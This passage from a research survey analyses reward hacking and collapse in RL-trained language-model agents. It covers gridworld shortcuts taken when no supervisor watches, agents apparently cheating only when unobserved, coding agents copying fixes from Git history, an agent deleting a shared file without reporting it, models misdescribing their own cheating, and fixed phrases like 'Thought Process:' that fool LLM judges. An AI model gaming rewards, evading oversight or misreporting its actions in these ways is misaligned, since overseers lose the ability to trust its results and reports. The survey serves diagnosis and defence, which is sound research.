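| Environment | What the observed reward misses | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut goes unpunished when nobody is watching | 28.1 / 13.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
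| Boat Race | Arrow tiles pay out without a completed lap | 9.4 / 12.7 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes dry tomatoes look watered | 13.3 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Sokoban | Some pushes are irreversible | 41.2 / 34.8 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Agents should not avoid being switched off | −33.4 / −17.8 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini sometimes stepped back and forth over a single arrow, and continued even after its written reasoning described the oscillation. Its reasoning was specific to the situation, but its behaviour defeated the task. Qwen3-Thinking completed laps, but its good score for accepting interruptions was accidental. It misidentified the interruption tile as an object to collect and walked into it.

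These scores are weak evidence of reward hacking because the prompts didn't tell the models the goal or the reward. A low hidden reward may only mean that a model guessed wrong about the purpose of the grid. When Çağatan and Zhao told the non-thinking version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Qwen3-Thinking scored 48.4 without that instruction, so ambiguity accounts for only part of the failure.

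The training experiments are more informative. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four rollouts and a KL coefficient of 0.01. They trained on two environments with a hidden reward and two without:

- In Absent Supervisor, every size of model learned the shortcut. The 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models ended with hidden rewards near zero. At 7 billion, two of three seeds reached about 25 in observed and 10 in hidden reward. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25.
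- In Boat Race, every size converged on stepping back and forth. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps.
- In Island Navigation, models up to 7 billion parameters walked into the water, which ends the episode. One run at 14 billion reached the goal reliably, but others did not.
- In Distributional Shift, where the layout changes, training worked at all sizes.

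Training widened the gap between observed and hidden reward, but it did not lower the agents' hidden reward. The untrained models had hidden rewards between −50 and −63 in Absent Supervisor and between −23 and −29 in Boat Race. The trained policies are therefore much worse than the best available policy, but with the untrained model as the reference, they do not meet the second half of Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

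Several changes to training failed to help:

- GiGPO, which gives credit to individual turns, produced the same behaviour as GRPO in Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
- Showing the agent its last ten steps instead of two made no difference there either.
- An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 had no useful effect, and one of 0.1 made the output incoherent.

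Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration. They argue that a capable model immediately finds a nearby reward and settles on it before discovering anything better. That explanation fits Island Navigation, where reaching the goal would earn more of the training reward. The agent loses a point with each step, so drowning quickly scores better than wandering without reaching the goal.

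In Absent Supervisor, neither better exploration nor finer credit assignment could solve the problem without a change to the reward. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe path, so an agent that explored perfectly would try both and choose the shortcut.

Boat Race falls in between. Qwen3-Thinking earned an observed reward of 24.1 with near-perfect laps, only slightly more than the 22 that trained agents earned by stepping back and forth. Even if a group included a rollout that completed laps, that rollout's advantage would probably be small. Groups of four also often miss rare behaviour. A strategy that the agent tries in 5% of rollouts appears in only 19% of groups, and Çağatan and Zhao did not test larger ones.

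Some of the trained agents were still reading the grid. An agent that steps back and forth needs to know which of two cells it occupies, but little else. In Island Navigation, the agents mistook water for the goal, so they may have read the grid closely but misunderstood it.

Absent Supervisor provides an indirect test, because the observed reward includes punishment for the shortcut whenever the supervisor is present. At 14 billion parameters, unpunished shortcuts account for the 15-point gap between observed and hidden reward. If the supervisor is present half the time, an agent that ignored it would lose another 15 points of observed reward to punishments. The agent instead scored about 40, roughly the estimated maximum, so it had probably learned to check for the supervisor and cheat only when unwatched. If so, its behaviour depended more on its input than that of an agent that always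 takes the shortcut.

### Training with flawed checkers

Coding agents are often rewarded for passing automatic tests, and they can exploit this reward just as agents do in toy grids. In the EvoTrainer experiments on software repair, by Chen and colleagues, agents exploited the tests in two different ways. One agent looked up reference solutions in the repository's Git history. Finding the right fix for a particular bug this way requires close attention to the task, so the agent was still using its input when it cheated.

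In the other case, the agent shortened its rollouts to a single turn when long ones earned less. Its correctness reward rose while its success on held-out tasks fell to zero. This meets the second condition of Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the agent became worse than its earlier self. An agent that stops after one turn cannot read the result of an action and respond to it. It might even earn its reward by giving the same output every time, although Chen and colleagues did not report whether its text still depended on the bug.

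The first exploit raised the held-out score, and the second lowered it. A held-out test therefore detects an exploit only if the exploit fails on that test.

### How often current agents cheat

Rates of cheating now differ widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a benchmark of ordinary tasks that an agent can complete by cheating, and reports how often each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

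Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect as reward hacking. In one case, an agent asked to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent had to find a large file to delete, so its actions depended on what it found in the cache.

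These figures come from testing finished models in situations chosen to elicit cheating, so they do not show how often models cheat in normal use or when in training the cheating began. With only 25 scenarios, small differences among the best models also mean little.

Earlier in 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating had cheated. In its cybersecurity tasks, models search for a hidden piece of text within set limits. AISI counts an action outside those limits as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, with 475 runs per model. If the runs were independent, the highest and lowest rates differ by about 2.4 standard errors, while the differences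 among the three OpenAI models could easily be chance. AISI's rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the two use different tasks and definitions.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI observed models searching online for solutions, attacking systems outside the target and probing the evaluation software for answers. These methods are not generic, since each requires the agent to discover something about its surroundings and act on it.

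AISI also concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, including alignment training, and not only on its capability. This qualifies the pattern that Pan and colleagues found when they compared larger and smaller agents trained on the same flawed reward. Commercial models differ in their rewards, training tasks and the effort their developers put into discouraging cheating, so a more capable model can cheat less than a weaker one from another company, even if greater capability makes more exploits available.

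Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

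## How collapse and reward hacking differ, and when they coincide

Template collapse is not reward hacking when the reward is task success. Skalse and colleagues' definition requires the proxy and true rewards to rank two policies in opposite orders, which is impossible here because the two rewards are the same. Collapse does not meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition either. That definition applies to a policy optimised for the proxy, but an agent that succeeds less often also earns less training reward.

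In practice, rewards usually differ a little from task success. If a collapsing Sokoban run solves fewer puzzles but earns more reward because it fails in fewer moves, it is also hacking the move penalty.

### Is the whole training objective a proxy?

One objection is that training maximises the sum of the reward and the KL, entropy and format terms. An agent could raise that sum while succeeding less often, which looks like hacking.

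The formal definitions do not strictly cover this case, because they apply to rewards that depend on what the agent does, while the KL and entropy terms depend on the policy's probabilities. Extending the definitions to include these terms would make them almost useless. The policy that maximises a regularised objective nearly always earns less reward than one that maximises reward alone, so almost every run with a KL penalty would count as hackable.

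A more useful question is whether a particular run traded success for regularisation. In Sokoban, a success scores about 11.6 points more than a failure after ten moves, so a fall in the success rate from 30% to 10% lowers the average score by about 2.3 points. With an entropy coefficient of 0.001, the entropy of a whole rollout would have to rise by about 2,300 nats to make up the loss. In a 500-token rollout, that is 4.6 nats per token, equivalent to about a hundred times as many equally likely choices for every token, which would make the text gibberish.

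GRPO changes this exchange rate between reward and entropy by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 4, entropy must rise by about 1.2 nats per token, which still triples the effective number of choices. A smaller KL penalty could make up for the lost reward only if the policy had first drifted about as many nats from the reference model. So if success falls sharply while entropy and KL stay level, the full objective has fallen too, and the agent has not hacked it. If entropy spikes, as it did in one of the collapsing runs that Wang and colleagues plot, it is impossible to tell from the curves alone whether the agent traded success for entropy.

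The format reward is a proxy, because designers use tags as a sign of orderly reasoning. An agent that writes perfect tags around generic text is hacking that reward. But the reward is too small to explain a large drop in task success.

A better objection is that whether an agent is reward hacking depends on the goal. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic reward checkers, point out that defining the true reward is a choice. If the goal includes valid reasoning, a correct answer with flawed steps should not earn full reward. Suppose an agent solves more puzzles while its reasoning turns into templates. It has improved for someone who only wants solved puzzles. But someone who supervises the agent by reading its reasoning needs that reasoning to be about the task, so for them success is only a proxy, and the agent may be hacking it.

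### A fixed phrase that satisfies a judge

Hacking and loss of input dependence clearly coincide when the reward model accepts the same output for almost any input. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the response, and answered YES or NO. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged.

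Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. Its whole response was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases and "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another 3%. The judge accepted about 90% of the responses.

These responses contain no answers, so the true accuracy was close to zero and the run fits both definitions of hacking. A proxy can still look sound beforehand, as this one did when the same judge agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers from a similar model (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

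Based on the published frequencies, the pooled responses have an entropy of about half a bit. Their mutual information with the question can be no higher than this, while identifying one question among 5,000 takes 12.3 bits. On average, responses to the same question varied just as little, so this was low-entropy collapse rather than template collapse. A policy that chose at random among many generic openings would have been in template collapse, and might have scored just as well with the judge.

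Zhao and colleagues went on to test ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and "Solution" in several languages, on five sets of questions. The false-positive rate is the share of these responses that a judge accepted:

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% |
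| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with extra negative examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty responses than those with 7 and 14 billion, which combined low false-positive rates with good judgement. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the question itself, compares its solution with the reference answer, and largely ignores the response. A test that removed the question from the judge's prompt supports this explanation. The change cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's average false-positive rate on school mathematics from 87.6% to zero, though on open-ended questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority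 of five verdicts raised the mathematics rate to 95.5%.

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject empty openings. They took 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all NO, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the ten test responses were among the added examples. As the table shows, ordinary training as a judge had already reduced the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the extra examples removed most of the remainder. Agreement with human graders stayed high. However, the repaired judge was tested only on a fixed list of phrases, not against a policy that was learning to get past it.

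Gupta and Joshi summarise a later experiment that tested a repair during training. With an ordinary judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Across two datasets, false positives caused eight collapses, and fine-tuning the judge on phrases known to fool it prevented all of them. A new search still found phrases that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

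A policy must also come across a flaw before it can exploit it. In another experiment in the survey, researchers deliberately added flaws to an arithmetic checker. The policy reached 85.6% accuracy when trained with the correct checker. When the checker also accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. The damage was greater when the policy already used the trigger more often and when the trigger brought more extra reward.

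### Scores that rise on random rewards

The true score can also rise when the reward carries no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip. After 300 steps, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, had risen by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little or got worse when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers.

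A simple model of checker errors predicts no learning here. If a checker accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones with probability $\rho^-$, and its errors are otherwise random, then the average reward gap between right and wrong answers shrinks by the factor

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

For a coin flip both probabilities are one half, so $J=0$.

Much of the gain came from something the model already did. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points, nearly half the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15.0 points without any training.

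The reason coin flips would favour the habit is less clear. The version of *Spurious Rewards* published at a 2026 conference attributes the effect to clipping, which gives common habits more room to grow. With the usual limit of 20%, clipping lets a token with a probability of 80% rise to 96% in one round of updates, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs on the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping. They also calculate that the raw random signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation doesn't settle the question, because random pushes partly cancel while a steady bias accumulates. A bias one seventeenth as large would catch up after about 17² ≈ 290 updates, roughly the number of steps Shao and colleagues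 used. The unclipped runs are better evidence, although Shao and colleagues found that accuracy in such runs could rise or fall by chance.

The alternative that Chen and colleagues propose is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If $n_c$ of $G$ answers are correct, the correct answers lose an expected

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

of their combined advantage, before any division by the standard deviation. For a group of 16, that is 4 when half the answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But this is exactly the advantage that a correct reward would have given them, so what remains is zero whatever the model's accuracy. The formula helps explain why strong models suffer little harm, but not why they improve.

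Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could do this for any problem. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards brought reliable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the gains from spurious rewards to a switch from reasoning to memorised answers.

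Leaked test questions cannot be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. They trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of general pre-training, and the other from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. When the later checkpoint generated the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the earlier checkpoint generated them, the later one gained only 4.5 points on average, nearly all of it from its best run, which reached 80.0%. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average.

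In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions used in training with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem. In one of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Neither the reward nor the random tokens contained any information about how to solve a problem, so the model must already have had the ability.

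Leaked questions probably explain much of the MATH-500 result, and abilities left over from earlier training explain at least some of the rest. In either case, a rising benchmark score does not show that the model learned from its reward. A run with random rewards is a useful control because it shows how much of the gain depends on the rewards being correct. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that was only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained with correct rewards.

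### Comparing the cases

In the table, reward variance means variance among attempts at the same task. Some entries are inferences from the agents' behaviour, because the researchers did not measure everything.

| Case | Proxy reward | True reward | Reward variance | Input dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race, stepping back and forth | High | Near zero | Probably low | Slight |
| Template collapse, rewarded for success | Flat, then falls | Same as proxy | Low | Low in the reasoning |
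| Self-locking | Rises | Same as proxy | Not reported | Higher for the opening description than for replies |
| End state with a prediction reward | Predictions perfect, total reward low | Zero | Near zero | Probably very low |
| Fixed phrase that satisfies a judge | About 90% | Near zero | Probably near zero | At most half a bit |
| Coin-flip reward | Stays near one half | Rises in some models | High | Still high |

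The prediction reward is the hardest case to classify. When Wang's four-billion-parameter agent collapsed from its peak, it lost about 3.4 points per episode from fewer successes. It gained at most 0.1 points for its predictions and probably less than one point from avoiding invalid actions, so its total reward fell too.

This was hacking if the proxy is the prediction score alone, but not if the proxy is the total reward. Treating the total reward as the proxy is more useful for diagnosis, because it shows that the updates had stopped increasing that reward.

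### Which checks separate the cases

Comparing the training reward with a held-out measure of true reward separates hacking from most other failures. In the judge experiment, the training reward was high and true accuracy was near zero, while in template collapse with a success reward, the two fall together. With coin-flip rewards, true accuracy rises and the training reward does not. But the comparison cannot distinguish self-locking from healthy learning, because both measures rise in both cases. The held-out measure also needs a different scorer, since the same one may share the training reward's flaw, and problems new to the model, since it may have memorized the old ones.

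Swapping inputs shows whether the reward depends on the output fitting its particular task. When a judge assigns the reward, one can shuffle a batch of responses among the questions and score them again. Honest answers should lose most of their reward, because the answer to one question is seldom right for another, while the response "Thought Process:" would lose almost nothing. The test needs one more round of judging but no independent answer key. Short answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, will sometimes still match by chance.

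A shuffle would not detect a cheat tailored to its task, such as looking up the right fix in a repository's history. Detecting that cheat requires the held-out comparison, with the history removed. Swapping in a reply that contradicts the agent's first guess tests for self-locking. For template collapse, cross-scoring tests the reasoning, and swapping the observation tests the actions.

Reward variance within groups is less informative than the other two checks. A value near zero can mean that every attempt succeeded, that every attempt failed, or that every attempt fooled the judge with the same phrase. High variance can be noise, as it would be if coin flips set the rewards. Scoring each response twice exposes that kind of noise, since two coin flips disagree half the time while a consistent checker repeats its score. But a consistent judge can still be wrong in the same way every time.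 When a reward has several parts, as in Wang's experiments, it also helps to record each part's variance separately.

### Why a KL penalty need not cure collapse

A KL penalty can stop hacking if it exceeds the extra reward from the exploit. The judge experiment used a coefficient of 0.01. If honest answers scored 0.5 on average, the fixed phrase scored 0.9, and the reference model would have written only that phrase about once in three million attempts, then always writing the phrase would give a divergence of about 15 nats. The penalty would be 0.15, well below the 0.4 gain in reward. A coefficient above about 0.027 would have removed the incentive, provided honest answers stayed close to the reference model.

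Collapse without reward differences is harder to prevent this way, because the penalty does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Take any set of responses to which the reference model gives a total probability $q$ on some input. A policy that writes only those responses, in the same proportions as before, makes each of them $1/q$ times as probable. Its divergence from the reference model is therefore

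$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log\frac1q.$$

If the reference model solves a puzzle 5% of the time, a policy that always solves it has a KL divergence of 3.0 nats from that model. The divergence is the same for a policy that always writes stock reasoning, if the reference model writes it 5% of the time. A KL coefficient large enough to rule out stock reasoning would therefore rule out the solution too, unless the reward favoured the solution. When every attempt in a group fails and earns the same reward, the group's rewards don't favour the solution.

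The penalty may still keep the agent's outputs dependent on its inputs, as it seemed to in Wang and colleagues' runs, but an agent that returns to a reference model with a 5% success rate will also succeed only 5% of the time.

If a KL penalty acts like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, it helps with over-optimisation because a policy partway through training is better than the initial or final one. But an agent that has never succeeded at a task may not have a better intermediate policy to stop at. It first needs attempts that earn different rewards.
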